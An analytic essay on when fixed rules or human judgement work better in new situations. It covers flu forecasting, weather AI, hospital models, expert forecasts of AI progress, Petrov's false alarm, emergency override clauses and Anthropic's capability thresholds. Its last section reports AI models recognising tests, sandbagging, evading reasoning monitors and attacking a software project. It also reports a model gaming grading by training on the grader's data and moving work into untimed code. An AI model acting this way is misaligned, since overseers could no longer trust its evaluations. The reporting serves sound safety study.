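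Changes to Google's search engine were a likely cause. The company had begun to suggest related searches and to show possible diagnoses to people who typed in symptoms such as "fever". This probably increased flu searches by people who didn't have flu, which changed the link between searching and illness. A simple projection from the CDC's reports, which come out about two weeks late, had an average error about a third smaller than Google's. Combining the two roughly halved Google's error, so the searches still contained useful information.

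### Record-breaking weather

Until recently, weather forecasting seemed to be another clear case of rules failing when conditions change. Traditional forecasting models use the equations of physics to calculate how the atmosphere will move, whereas AI models learn from decades of past weather. Zhang and colleagues tested three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, on record-breaking heat, cold and wind around the world. The models underestimated how often records would be broken and by how much, and their errors grew with the margin of the record. The researchers concluded that the structure of AI models limits their ability to forecast weather beyond past extremes.

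*Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) argues that the result doesn't support such a strong conclusion. Each of those models gave a single forecast, and a model trained to minimise squared error learns to predict the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose a town's record is 40°C, and tomorrow's high is equally likely to be 37°C or 41°C. The best single forecast by this standard is 39°C. If researchers look only at days that broke the record, the forecast will be 2 degrees too low every time, although nobody could have made a better one from the same information.

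Newer AI models produce an ensemble, a set of forecasts that shows the range of likely outcomes, so researchers can check whether the models gave a record a reasonable probability. Van Velthoven and colleagues compared four of these models with the physics-based ensemble of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, using weather over land in 2022. The AI models did better on heat and cold records at almost every lead time, and their advantage on heat records grew with the margin by which the record was broken. Their advantage on wind records shrank as the margin and the lead time increased. In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) found that 39–45% of heat records in 2022, depending on the lead time, were hotter than every forecast in the physics-based ensemble. For two AI models, the figure was 9–21%.

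Both studies cover a single year, and they disagree about the physics-based ensemble's errors. Van Velthoven's team found that it predicted extreme heat records too often, while Wessel's team found that it predicted heat records too rarely. The two teams checked the forecasts against different reconstructions of the actual weather, and Van Velthoven's team shows that the choice of reconstruction can reverse the ranking of models. Still, both teams found that the AI models did better on record heat.

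Record heat may be a fairly easy test of a rule. The mix of cases changes but the physics of the atmosphere does not, so much of what a model has learned about how weather develops should still apply. Google Flu Trends, by contrast, relied on a link between searches and flu that a company could change by redesigning a web page. A rule can therefore work on a case unlike any in a place's records and fail on one that looks ordinary.

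### Checking a rule in a new setting

Meehl and his colleagues never claimed that a rule would work everywhere, and the 1989 review by Dawes, Faust and Meehl called for re-checking rules in new settings. Grove and Meehl later replied to clinicians who say that a published formula may not suit their patients. They argue that if a formula is 20% more accurate than clinicians in several studies around the world, it could lose 10% in a new clinic and still be ahead. They would want a positive reason to think that the clinic's patients are extremely unlike others, and a clinic can at least compare ages and diagnoses.

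They add that the same doubt applies to people. A psychologist who trains in one city and takes a job in another brings a "subjective equation" that nobody has tested on the new patients.

These are good replies, but the 20% lead is a favourable assumption. Many comparisons ended in a tie, and a formula that starts level with clinicians would fall behind if it lost 10% and the clinicians lost less. The replies also deal mainly with moving a rule to a new place, but a rule that passes its test in a new clinic can still fail there five years later.

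Re-checking a borrowed formula with the simple tally that Grove and Meehl recommend takes little effort, at least where outcomes are easy to observe. A tally of 30 cases would usually reveal a large drop in accuracy, since a 90% accurate rule should get about 27 right and a 60% accurate one about 18. Small declines are harder to detect, and even 300 cases are too few to reliably distinguish 90% accuracy from 87%. Some outcomes also take years to appear. A probation service that counts new arrests over two years will learn how well its tool worked on people it assessed two years ago.

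### Simple weights

Some rules lose less accuracy than others when applied to a new population. Grove and Meehl report that if the best weights differ considerably between two populations, a formula with equal weights will usually predict better in each population than the formula tuned to the other.

Suppose that two unrelated facts, measured on the same scale, completely determine an outcome. In one hospital the outcome is three times the first fact plus the second. In another it is the first fact plus three times the second. A formula tuned to the first hospital correlates perfectly with outcomes there, but its correlation in the second is only 0.6. A formula that adds the two facts has a correlation of 0.89 in both.

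Equal weights provide this protection but lose some accuracy in the setting where the rule was developed. In Grove's meta-analysis, weighted formulas did best, and simple sums did less well. Equal weights also don't help when a fact that used to be a good sign becomes a bad one, or when the base rate changes. In the flu example, the winter probabilities would be wrong in July whatever weights the checklist gave the symptoms.

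### Monitoring

A hospital can suspect a shift before it knows patients' outcomes. Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, used the records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals to build and test a model that predicts death in hospital within two weeks. Their monitoring system compares the model's predictions for recent patients with those for earlier patients, and tests whether the two sets differ by more than chance would explain. If they do, the system raises an alarm and the model is updated with newer data. In a simulation of daily use from March 2019 to August 2020, these updates significantly improved the model's performance during the pandemic.

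Some of the shifts had mundane causes. At one hospital, the number of two common blood tests performed changed, and the model's AUC for patients with respiratory disease fell by 0.12. Two other hospitals upgraded a different blood test with no detectable shift. A model trained on patients at academic hospitals also worked at community hospitals, but not the other way round. It would be hard to guess in advance which of these changes would affect a model's performance.

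Whether a hospital detects a shift in its patients also depends on the length of the period it examines. The researchers found no shift when they compared the pandemic as a whole with earlier years. When they looked at 14 days at a time, they found one only in April 2020, during the first wave.

*Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, a simulation study using retinal photographs, also concludes that effective tools exist for detecting clinically important shifts. It recommends testing them on real shifts before relying on them in live use.

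None of these methods can detect a pure change in the link between facts and outcome if they use only facts and predictions. The new patients look like the old ones and get the same predictions, but their outcomes differ. *A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models* warns against treating the lack of a visible difference in the data as proof that no shift has occurred. Detecting such a change requires continued collection of outcomes, which takes time and money. For Google Flu Trends, the CDC was already doing this work. Each week's error helped to predict the next week's, so a routine comparison with the CDC's reports would have exposed the problem early.

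### Revising a failing rule

Once monitoring reveals a problem, an organisation can often fix the rule instead of asking staff to override it case by case. In 2022 Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which hospitals can tune to their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems while the old version ran silently in the background. The new version was better at every site, with AUCs ranging from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one.

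The revised model still raises many false alarms. At a cut-off that catches 60% of sepsis cases, only 13–26% of the patients it flags have sepsis. The cut-off needed to catch that share ranged from a score of 14 at one site to 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another's cut-off could get very different results. The revision also doesn't help hospitals that haven't adopted it. In August 2025, three years after its release, more than 100 organisations were still using the original model.

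Revision also helps the physics-based weather ensemble. When Wessel and colleagues applied a standard statistical correction to its forecasts, the share of heat records hotter than every forecast fell from 39–45% to 9–16%. However, the corrected ensemble predicted records too often and still scored worse than the AI models on measures of the whole forecast.

In the worked example, overriding raised a failing rule's accuracy from 60% to 74%. If a revision brought the rule back to 85%, it would get 850 of 1,000 cases right without any overrides. If the same person kept overriding it, they would correct 75 wrong verdicts but change 85 correct ones to wrong, lowering accuracy slightly to 84%.

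Revising a rule takes time, however, and meanwhile an organisation has to keep using the failing rule, let people override it, or suspend it as Michigan did. The wait depends mostly on how quickly outcomes arrive. A model that predicts deaths within two weeks can be revised for a new disease in a month or two, but a parole board might need years. A novel situation has no adequate set of similar past cases, so there are no outcomes yet to base a revision on, and people have to choose between the old rule and their own judgement.

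## Does human judgement hold up better in unprecedented situations?

A rule's good record on older cases is weak evidence of how it will perform in a situation without precedent. People often conclude that a person should decide instead, which follows only if the change harms human judgement less than it harms the rule. That isn't obvious, because people learn from past cases too.

Suffering less isn't quite enough. Suppose that the rule is right in a share R of the old cases and the person in a share J, and that in the new situation their accuracy falls by r and j. The person is then more accurate than the rule only if J − j is greater than R − r, or in other words if

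r − j > R − J.

People outperform a rule in unprecedented situations only if the rule's accuracy falls further than theirs by more than its original lead. If a rule's accuracy falls from 85% to 65% while a person's falls from 70% to 60%, the person has held up better but is still 5 percentage points behind.

### Prediction from theory

The best reason to expect people to cope with new situations is that they can sometimes use a theory to reason about things that have never happened. Meehl's example was the first atomic bomb. Before it was tested in July 1945, an actuary would have had no nuclear explosions to count. The physicists expected the bomb to explode because they had a theory of chain reactions and had measured how readily plutonium atoms split and how many neutrons they released. They trusted the simpler uranium design so much that the United States dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima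 three weeks after the July test without having tested a complete bomb of that type.

Dawes, Faust and Meehl set out three requirements for this kind of prediction. The forecaster needs access to the main causes of the outcome, accurate measurements of them, and a well-tested theory that connects them to the outcome. The clinician who predicted from a dream that Jones would drop out of therapy had none of these.

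Even in physics, leaving out one main cause can ruin a forecast. In March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll. Its designers expected an explosion equal to about 6 million tonnes of TNT, but it was equal to 15 million, and fallout reached inhabited islands. Their general theory of fusion was sound, but they had wrongly assumed that lithium-7, which made up more than half of the lithium in the fuel, would contribute almost nothing.

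Meehl's bomb example is a strong argument against relying only on past frequencies, but a weaker one for handing the decision to a person. The physicists at Los Alamos calculated for weeks at a time with desk calculators and punched-card machines, rather than combining the facts in their heads. A theory precise enough to predict a new case is usually precise enough to turn into a fixed procedure, as weather services did with the physics of the atmosphere. People still have to decide whether the theory applies and whether it leaves something out, and the Bikini test shows that experts can be badly wrong about what it leaves out.

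### People working with models on unfamiliar cases

Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, tested whether people lose less accuracy than a model does on unfamiliar kinds of cases. They suspected that earlier experiments had given models an unfair advantage by testing them on the same kind of cases they had learned from. In two tasks, they trained a simple model on defendants in their mid-twenties or older and then tested it on younger ones as well. In a third, they trained the model to predict which of five professions a person had from longer online biographies and then tested it on very short ones.

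For each task the researchers recruited 1,296 crowdworkers, each of whom judged ten familiar cases and ten unfamiliar ones. A sixth of them worked without help from the model. The table compares this group's accuracy with the model's on the same cases.

| Task | People, familiar cases | People, unfamiliar cases | Model, familiar cases | Model, unfamiliar cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will the defendant break the terms of pretrial release? | 60.9% | 55.9% | 68.4% | 55.0% |
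| Will the defendant reoffend within two years? | 60.0% | 54.5% | 65.5% | 56.1% |
| What is this person's profession? | 63.5% | 68.4% | 84.1% | 76.6% |

People held up better than the model in all three tasks. On pretrial release, the model lost 13.4 points and people lost 5.0. That difference of 8.4 points exceeded the model's original lead of 7.5, so people finished slightly ahead. On reoffending, the difference was 3.9 points, smaller than the model's original lead of 5.5, so the model stayed ahead. On professions, people did better on the short biographies than on the long ones but were still 8.2 points behind the model.

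The narrow win on pretrial release is also unimpressive. Half of the defendants in the test broke their release terms, so a coin toss would have been right 50% of the time. Both the model and the people had become nearly useless on young defendants.

Other crowdworkers saw the model's explanations during training, and some of them also saw its predictions while they judged the cases. None of these groups did significantly better than the model alone on unfamiliar cases, and all of them did significantly worse on the short biographies.

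The researchers chose the age and length limits that reduced the model's accuracy the most, which favoured people. But the participants were at a disadvantage because they were crowdworkers, not judges, and saw only the facts that the model had. The experiment therefore didn't test people who knew why the new cases were different. The results do suggest that people don't become better at weighing the same facts merely because the cases are new to the model.

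The crowdworkers noticed the problem in some tasks and not in others. In both defendant tasks, they accepted fewer of the model's wrong predictions about young people than about older ones. But in the biography task, they agreed with the model more often on short biographies, where it was less accurate. Liu and colleagues also ran a pilot study in which participants explained their thinking aloud. One participant rejected a prediction that a defendant would break his terms, reasoning that a drug offence "is not something serious". The participant was predicting from a theory, but nobody had tested that theory, so it fails the third requirement.

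People also find it hard to switch between trusting a model and doubting it. In *Warnings and Endorsements*, DosSantos DiSorbo, Ferreira and colleagues asked participants to adjust an algorithm's predictions. Some participants saw only cases like those in the algorithm's training data, some saw only unusual cases, and others saw a mixture. Ideally, people would make larger adjustments to the unusual cases. Those who saw the mixture adjusted both kinds too similarly, and their answers were 143–176% further from the best possible prediction than those of people who saw only one kind. Participants apparently struggled mainly to tell the two kinds of case apart, which people also have to do when a new situation arises among ordinary ones.

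When on-screen messages warned participants about unusual cases and reassured them about ordinary ones, their distance from the best prediction fell by 49%. Park et al. (2021), in *Reliable and Trustworthy Machine Learning for Health Using Dataset Shift Detection*, found a similar effect with a confidence score that drops when medical data look unlike the training data. Participants relied on results with a high score and disregarded those with a low one. In both experiments, a fixed procedure signalled when people should use their own judgement. But such signals, like the hospital monitoring systems, catch only differences that appear in the recorded data.

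Blending human and model judgements with fixed weights avoids having to choose between them, but weights that suit one field may be wrong in the next. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) tested such a blend of human and AI forecasts by setting the weights using every topic but one, then applying them to the topic left out. The blend lost accuracy on some new topics but not on others, and on questions about closing prices it did better than a blend fitted to those questions. The paper concludes that the relation between human and AI forecasts can vary with the topic in ways that are "difficult to anticipate". In a novel situation, there are also no outcomes from which to correct the weights.

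### How well experts have predicted AI progress

AI research is a good place to test expert judgement about the unprecedented, because people have made dated forecasts of things no machine had ever done. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, an organisation that studies how to improve forecasts, ran a tournament on threats to humanity. The 169 participants were experts in the relevant fields and "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record in earlier forecasting contests. By 2025 the institute knew the answers to 38 of the 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to the AI results that actually occurred:

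| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both the superforecasters and the experts expected much slower progress in AI, and the superforecasters did worse. On the Brier score, where lower is better, a forecast of 2.3% for something that happens scores 0.95, while a forecast of 50% scores 0.25. The four results aren't independent, though, because they all depended on the same general improvement in AI. A forecaster who misjudged that improvement was bound to miss several of them.

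The participants overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million tonnes and the experts' was 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Experts were closer than superforecasters on AI but further off on carbon capture, so a decision-maker in 2022 couldn't have fixed the forecasts by always adjusting them towards faster progress or by always preferring one group.

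The institute also compared the participants with two mechanical methods. One assumed that nothing would change, and the other extended the current trend. Individual forecasters did not beat either method. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than the individual forecasts. There was weak evidence that it beat the no-change method, but it did not beat the trend method.

This comparison covers all 38 questions, including those on nuclear weapons and climate technology. The mechanical methods did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly. The result therefore doesn't show that extrapolating trends would have predicted AI progress better than people did. Some events also have no past trend to extrapolate. To predict an AI system's first gold medal, for example, a forecaster would have needed a trend in something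 else, such as scores on easier mathematics problems, and a view about how that trend related to winning gold.

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. One question is about METR's time horizon, which is the length of software task, in hours of skilled human work, that an AI model completes at a given success rate. According to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the record at an 80% success rate was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April 2026. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, so most of the increase that the panel expected over eight months had occurred in under three weeks.

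A trend line would have missed this jump too. The panel's short-term forecast roughly matched the existing trend. It had the record growing from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of December, which means doubling about every seven months, close to the long-run rate METR had reported in 2025. At that rate, the record would have been about 1.6 hours on 8 May. The panel's longer forecast was slower than the trend. Doubling every seven months would take the record from 1.5 to 8 hours by about September 2027, but the median expert gave only an even chance of reaching 8 hours by 2030. The median superforecaster's date was 2028.

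The panel's experts also disagree with one another so much that leaving a decision to an expert could lead to quite different results depending on which expert is chosen. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that disagreement between experts accounted for roughly half of the variation in the panel's forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty for the other half. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median forecasts for AI's performance on a very hard programming test in 2030 were low, but a quarter of the superforecasters expected AI to solve at least 60% of the problems by then.

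These forecasters lacked much of what the bomb's designers had. AI researchers can measure some of the main causes of progress, such as the computing power used in training, but they have no well-tested theory for predicting from those measurements when a particular ability will arrive. Without one, people seem to extrapolate past trends with some added caution, which hasn't served them well on AI.

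### Stanislav Petrov's false alarm

The best-known story in favour of human judgement comes from the Cold War. Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty in a bunker near Moscow, was supposed to report an attack to his superiors. He instead told them it was a false alarm, and he was right. The satellites had registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as missile launches.

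Petrov later gave sensible reasons for his judgement. He expected a real first strike to involve hundreds of missiles, since an attack with five would invite retaliation while destroying almost nothing. He knew that the system was new and didn't fully trust it. Soviet ground radar, which was independent of the satellites, showed no missiles. Even so, he put the odds of a real attack at about fifty-fifty. Nobody knows whether a different report would have led to a launch, because his superiors would have made that decision.

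His success is still very little evidence about human judgement in general. Suppose one officer in ten always recognises a false alarm and the rest do no better than a coin toss. An officer of the first kind is only twice as likely as the others to get a single false alarm right, so learning that an officer did so should raise the chance that he is of the first kind from 10% to about 18%.

An officer who ignored every alarm would also have been right that night. To judge whether people improve on a warning system, we need to know how often they reject false warnings and how often they reject true ones. Every warning of a nuclear attack on the United States or the Soviet Union has been false, so we don't know how often officers would reject a true one. We therefore can't tell from the record whether an officer who rejected a false warning was perceptive or would have dismissed a real attack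 too.

We also hear stories like this selectively. In November 1979, American warning computers showed a massive Soviet attack after a training scenario got into the live system. Officers compared the display with data directly from the satellites and radars, found no sign of an attack, and stood down. They also correctly dismissed a false warning, but they did it through a routine check, and hardly anyone remembers their names.

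The 1979 case suggests that Petrov's judgement was valuable because nobody had yet revised the rule, which is not the lesson people usually draw from him. Two of his reasons, the lack of radar confirmation and the small number of missiles, would have applied to any similar alarm. The Soviet command could have written them into its procedure, so that a handful of launches seen by satellite alone did not count as an attack. The revised rule would have protected against the same error on nights when Petrov was off duty.

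The possible consequences also gave him good reason to dismiss the alarm, even if he thought it was as likely to be real as false. If he wrongly dismissed it, Soviet leaders would lose some minutes of warning, but radar would still detect the missiles before they landed, leaving time to correct the mistake. Wrongly confirming it might lead them to start a nuclear war over a reflection.

### Emergency clauses in aviation and nuclear power

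US regulators in two safety-critical industries allow for unforeseen situations by giving the person in charge written authority to break the rules in an emergency, under certain conditions.

The aviation clause, section 91.3(b) of title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations, applies in "an in-flight emergency requiring immediate action". The pilot in command may then deviate from any of the general flight rules in part 91, but only "to the extent required to meet that emergency". The Federal Aviation Administration may demand a written report afterwards.

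Each condition on the emergency exception rules out some overrides. When smoke fills an airliner's cabin, the captain may exceed the usual limit of 250 knots below 10,000 feet if this gets the aircraft to a runway sooner. She may not exceed it merely because she is late or considers it too low for modern aircraft. Once the danger has passed, the limit applies again. The exception relies on her ability to recognise a fire, which she can do about as reliably as a sociologist can recognise a broken leg. She doesn't have to be better than the rules at prediction in general.

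The nuclear clause, 10 CFR 50.54(x), is narrower. It lets the operator of a power plant depart from its licence conditions or technical specifications, the binding limits on how it may run the reactor, but only in an emergency and only if the action is reasonable and "immediately needed to protect the public health and safety". Unlike the aviation clause, it also requires that no permitted action that would give "adequate or equivalent protection is immediately apparent".

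The next paragraph of the regulation requires a licensed senior operator to approve the departure beforehand. If the plant departs from its technical specifications, it must also tell the Nuclear Regulatory Commission as soon as practical and within an hour at most. The regulator therefore hears about these overrides when they happen, whether or not they turn out well, whereas most parole boards and probation services don't hear about their false exceptions as reliably.

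The nuclear clause works in one direction only. If the permitted ways of cooling a damaged reactor have failed, the crew may use a forbidden one to prevent a release of radiation. The crew may not use the clause to keep a reactor running past a limit because a shutdown would be expensive, however sure they are that the limit is too strict. Saving money, meeting a schedule and protecting the company's equipment for its own sake are not grounds for departure. (A separate paragraph covers national security emergencies, which need an act of Congress or a presidential order.)

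A simple calculation supports this restriction. Suppose that the operating limits are the right guide in 99 emergencies out of 100, and that failing to protect the public does 20 times as much harm as a needless precaution. An override that adds protection is then justified only if the operator is at least about five times as likely to depart from the limits when the limits are wrong as when they are right. For an override that removes protection, the required ratio is 1,980. A trained crew could plausibly meet the first standard, but it's hard to see how anyone could show that a crew met the second, since measuring it would take thousands of emergencies.

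Both clauses also apply only when there is too little time to change the rule. A pilot with smoke in the cabin can't wait for the Federal Aviation Administration to amend the speed limit, but a utility that disagrees with an operating limit when there is no emergency can apply for a change to its licence. Its engineers may well be right that the limit is too cautious, but they have to run the reactor within it until they convince the regulator.

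## How rapid AI progress wears out capability thresholds

A reactor crew can check many of its operating limits by reading an instrument. Capability thresholds are harder to apply because they describe what an AI model could help somebody do, which developers have to infer from tests. Even a sensible threshold is of little use if developers can't tell from the tests whether a model has crossed it.

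Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has left an unusually full record of this difficulty. Its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, dates from September 2023 and is now in its ninth version.

### Anthropic's biological-weapons threshold

Under the 2023 policy, a model with enough biological skill to help make dangerous weapons would need stricter safeguards against misuse and theft. GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy, reports in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) shows that, under the early policy, Anthropic also chose its tests in advance and ran them every three months. It aimed for a sixfold buffer in scale, so that the tests would give warning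 while a model was still well short of the threshold.

This nearly mechanical rule lasted about a year. In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that its tests in one domain were not designed to establish the buffer, because its methods couldn't confidently make the predictions this required. Version 2.0 dropped the buffer and the preset tests, and instead required Anthropic to make a case that each model was far enough from the threshold. Anthropic explained that preset tests could miss new dangers or be triggered by harmless abilities, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand.

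In May 2025 Anthropic switched on the stricter safeguards as a precaution, although it had not established that a model had crossed the threshold. The safeguards included classifiers, which are separate AI systems that scan questions and answers and block dangerous content.

Anthropic was still unsure nine months later, when it announced version 3.0 of the policy in February and described a "zone of ambiguity" (Anthropic, 2026). Its models passed most of the quick, easy biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk from a given model was low. But passing those tests didn't show that the risk was high, since answering questions about viruses is much easier than making one. Anthropic had also supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, partly because stronger models are available by the time such studies finish.

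A model family doesn't stay in such a zone forever. In April 2026 Anthropic still found it "hard to be confident" whether its newest model could significantly help people with basic technical training to make known weapons. By September it had judged, in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, that the model had this ability. The 16 months of doubt since May 2025 made little practical difference to this threshold, because the safeguards were already running.

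### Tests that no longer separate models

A test is saturated when models score near the top of it and it no longer separates them. Several examples appear in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the company withheld from general release that April. (A system card is a developer's report on how it tested a model.)

For each biology test, Anthropic sets a score that it would regard as notable. For two long virology tasks, the mark is 0.80. Mythos Preview scored 0.81 and 0.94, and its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, had scored 0.79 and 0.91. On a set of virology questions with images, the mark is the average score of human experts, 0.221. Opus 4.6 had already reached 0.483, and Mythos Preview reached 0.574. Scores on this last test can still rise, so it isn't strictly saturated, but Anthropic no longer learned anything new from seeing a model pass the mark.

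A test that every dangerous model passes becomes less informative as more harmless models pass it too. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a new model is dangerous. If only one in ten harmless models can pass the test, a pass raises that chance to about 71%. A few years later, harmless models have become much better at general biology, and nine in ten of them pass. A pass now raises the chance from 20% to only about 22%. A fail would still be excellent evidence of safety, but hardly any new models fail.

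The same thing happened to Anthropic's tests for a second danger, AI that speeds up AI research itself. The tests set tasks such as making a piece of code run faster, and a model that failed them lacked skills it would need to accelerate research. Mythos Preview passed the marks equivalent to eight hours of skilled human work on every task, and two of the three marks equivalent to 40 hours. Anthropic published the scores for comparison but didn't use them in its decision.

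Anthropic relied instead on trends and opinion. It surveyed 18 of its staff, and one thought that Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level researcher. Four others gave it an even chance of doing so after three months' work on the software around it. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall if it questioned the staff further, as they had after the previous release, but this time it didn't follow up. The main reason for its conclusion was that the model did not seem close to replacing its researchers in daily work. One official, the Responsible Scaling Officer, made this qualitative judgement, and Anthropic conceded that its basis was hard to show outsiders. More generally, Anthropic wrote that its judgements of capability "increasingly rely on subjective judgments rather than easy-to-interpret empirical results."

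This is clinical judgement in Meehl's sense, and an actuary would ask how often it has been right. Anthropic did some checking of this kind. In the first weeks of internal use, staff credited Mythos Preview with several major research contributions. Anthropic looked into each one and found that the contribution was real but smaller than it had first seemed, or of a different kind. But Anthropic admits that it followed up only the claims of success, so the check could find overestimates of the model but not underestimates.

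On some tests, models were still well short of the threshold. In one trial, biologists with PhDs but no weapons experience had 16 hours to write a laboratory protocol for a difficult virus already described in print. Graders looked for 18 critical failures, any one of which would ruin the work. Anthropic would have considered an average below 1.8 failures notable. The 12 people who used Mythos Preview averaged 4.3, compared with 6.6 for ten people using Opus 4.6. The trial therefore did not prove high risk, but it showed that the newer model helped more.

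The trial was also too small to measure progress precisely. In an earlier round, ten people using the older Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 failures, fewer than the group using its successor. The earlier group could spread their hours over four days, while the later groups had three, and with so few people, chance could easily explain the rest of the difference.

### Models that recognise a test

A test can also fail because the model behaves differently when it is being tested. It might behave well only when it detects an evaluation, or deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous skills, which researchers call sandbagging. In both cases, the test score no longer predicts later behaviour. Because the scores themselves look normal, this resembles the case where only the link between facts and outcome changes, which hospital monitoring can't detect.

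Developers take the problem seriously. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic's researchers tried to measure the model's unspoken awareness of being tested and to suppress the internal representations behind it. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that "evaluation awareness may be more prevalent than we believe". OpenAI reported in its November 2026 system card for GPT-6.2 Astra that the model showed more signs of knowing it was being evaluated and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

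Signs that a model recognises a test make good results hard to interpret. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, replayed a scenario in which Claude Mythos 5 had attacked a real software project. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), the institute found that newer Claude models attacked less often but more often said they were being tested. The lower attack rate alone can't show whether the models had become safer or better at spotting a test.

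When a model can tell it is being tested, that is a serious problem for tests of how it chooses to behave. It matters less for thresholds that rely on tests of biological knowledge, because a high score is still good evidence of ability whatever the model believes about its situation, and only low scores become suspect.

Models can also inflate their scores. On one of the AI research tasks, Mythos Preview found the grader's data and trained its forecasting program on them. On another, it moved the work into a part of the program that wasn't timed. Anthropic caught both tricks and excluded the affected runs. A bug lowered scores by limiting some models to a fifth of the text they could handle, so Anthropic had to repeat its tests of Opus 4.6.

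### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic gave three reasons for rewriting its policy in February 2026, and only one, the zone of ambiguity, concerns testing. Even perfect tests would not have solved the other two, which were a political climate hostile to regulation and safeguards at the higher levels that Anthropic thought one company might be unable to achieve alone. Protection against theft by the most capable states, for example, would probably need help from national security agencies.

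Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its competitors do from what it recommends for the whole industry. For known biological weapons, the company plans to keep its existing protections or improve on them. It recommends that all developers make a strong argument that small groups won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing their models. Anthropic expects to meet that standard but doesn't guarantee that it will.

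Anthropic replaced its general promise to pause with conditional ones. It will delay development and deployment if it has or will soon have a model that could dramatically speed up research, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, until it can argue strongly that the risk is contained. It will also delay if necessary to match competitors who can all make such an argument. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, points out in *responsible scaling policy v3* that the company had always been able to revise its commitments, although readers could easily have thought otherwise.

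Anthropic has replaced fixed lists of safeguards for future models with a published roadmap of safety goals and, every three to six months, a Risk Report on all its public models and some internal ones. Outside experts must review the report if both the report covers a model that could dramatically speed up research and Anthropic has removed important information from the public version.

The thresholds kept changing after that:

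| Version | Date | Change to thresholds or testing |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Preset tests every three months, with a sixfold buffer |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | A case for each model replaces preset tests; new threshold for AI research |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | New threshold for help to state weapons programmes; AI research threshold split in two |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Company plans separated from industry recommendations; Risk Reports |
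| 3.1 | April 2026 | AI research threshold clarified |
| 3.3 | May 2026 | Threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons rewritten |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | AI research threshold rewritten |

Versions 2.2 and 3.2 changed security and oversight. Version 3.4 was still current when Anthropic (2026) last updated its policy page, on 2 December.

All these changes are revisions, not overrides. A hospital revises a sepsis score by checking it against patients who did or didn't have sepsis, but Anthropic had no such outcomes to check its thresholds against, so it revised them after finding them hard to apply.

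In version 3.0, the novel-weapons threshold covered models that could "significantly help" a capable group to develop weapons far worse than past catastrophes. Anthropic acknowledged in April that on a very literal reading Mythos Preview and many other models already did this, because they make almost any scientist more productive. Under the new wording, a model crosses the threshold if a well-funded team could use it in place of one of the few hundred specialists whose skills such a project would otherwise need. This is much clearer, but it also resolves the ambiguity in the way that is less demanding for the company, so an outsider can't easily tell whether Anthropic clarified the threshold or loosened it.

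### A threshold that needed three definitions

The threshold for AI research had a similar history but a different outcome. In version 3.0, a model crossed it if it could "compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling the speed at which AI improves or doubling researchers' productivity, a much lower bar. Version 3.1 settled on the first meaning.

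Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) adds an example in which computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each grow threefold in a normal year, or ninefold together. Doubling the rate of progress would fit two years' growth into one, a factor of 9 × 9 = 81. Anthropic decided that the threshold would not be met if AI sped up research but other factors slowed it down, leaving overall progress no faster than before, because the threshold is meant to catch the start of a runaway process. It wrote that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

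Outside reviewers with good access had trouble too. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic's own researchers were also very unsure how to combine it.

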